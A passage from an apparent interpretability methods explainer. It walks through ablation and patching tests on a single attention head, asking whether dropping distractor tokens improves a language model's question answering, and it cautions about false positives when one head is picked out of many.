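| Restrict only this head | 364 correct, with 22 gained and 8 lost (p = 0.016) | Restricting this head alone improves some answers |
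| In this head, remove the dropped tokens' contribution without enlarging the rest, then do the reverse | 363 and 351 correct | The dropped tokens' contribution did harm, and stronger weight on the kept tokens explains little of the gain |
| Restore the dropped tokens to this head in groups of equal attention weight | Passages on similar subjects bring back the errors, but other text doesn't | Those passages were distractors for this head on these questions |
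| Replace the head's output with its output from a prompt whose evidence gives a different answer | The model often gives the different answer | The head also carries information about the evidence |

After the first step, the researcher can't attribute the gain to this head, because the selector changed every head at once. The researcher also can't call the dropped tokens useless, because fifteen answers became wrong without them, though some of those answers may have been near-guesses.

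The third step needs care if the researcher found the head by trying them all. Even if restricting a head never had any effect, about 16 of the 1,024 heads in a model like Llama-3.1-8B would reach a p-value of 0.016 by chance. The researcher should choose the head using one set of questions and repeat the test on another.

The fourth step is the first to support the denoising explanation over sharpening. If most of the gain had come from enlarging the kept tokens' contribution, the head's problem would have been weak attention to the evidence, and the dropped content might have been harmless. The fifth step identifies the harmful text. It also shows that attention weight can't be used to measure importance, since groups with equal weight had different effects.

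By the last row, the researcher can say that this head reads both evidence and distractors on these questions, and that reading the distractors causes some errors. The claim would be limited to this kind of question. If the researcher had fine-tuned the model with the selector before running the tests, the claim would also be limited to the fine-tuned model, whose heads may have taken on different functions.
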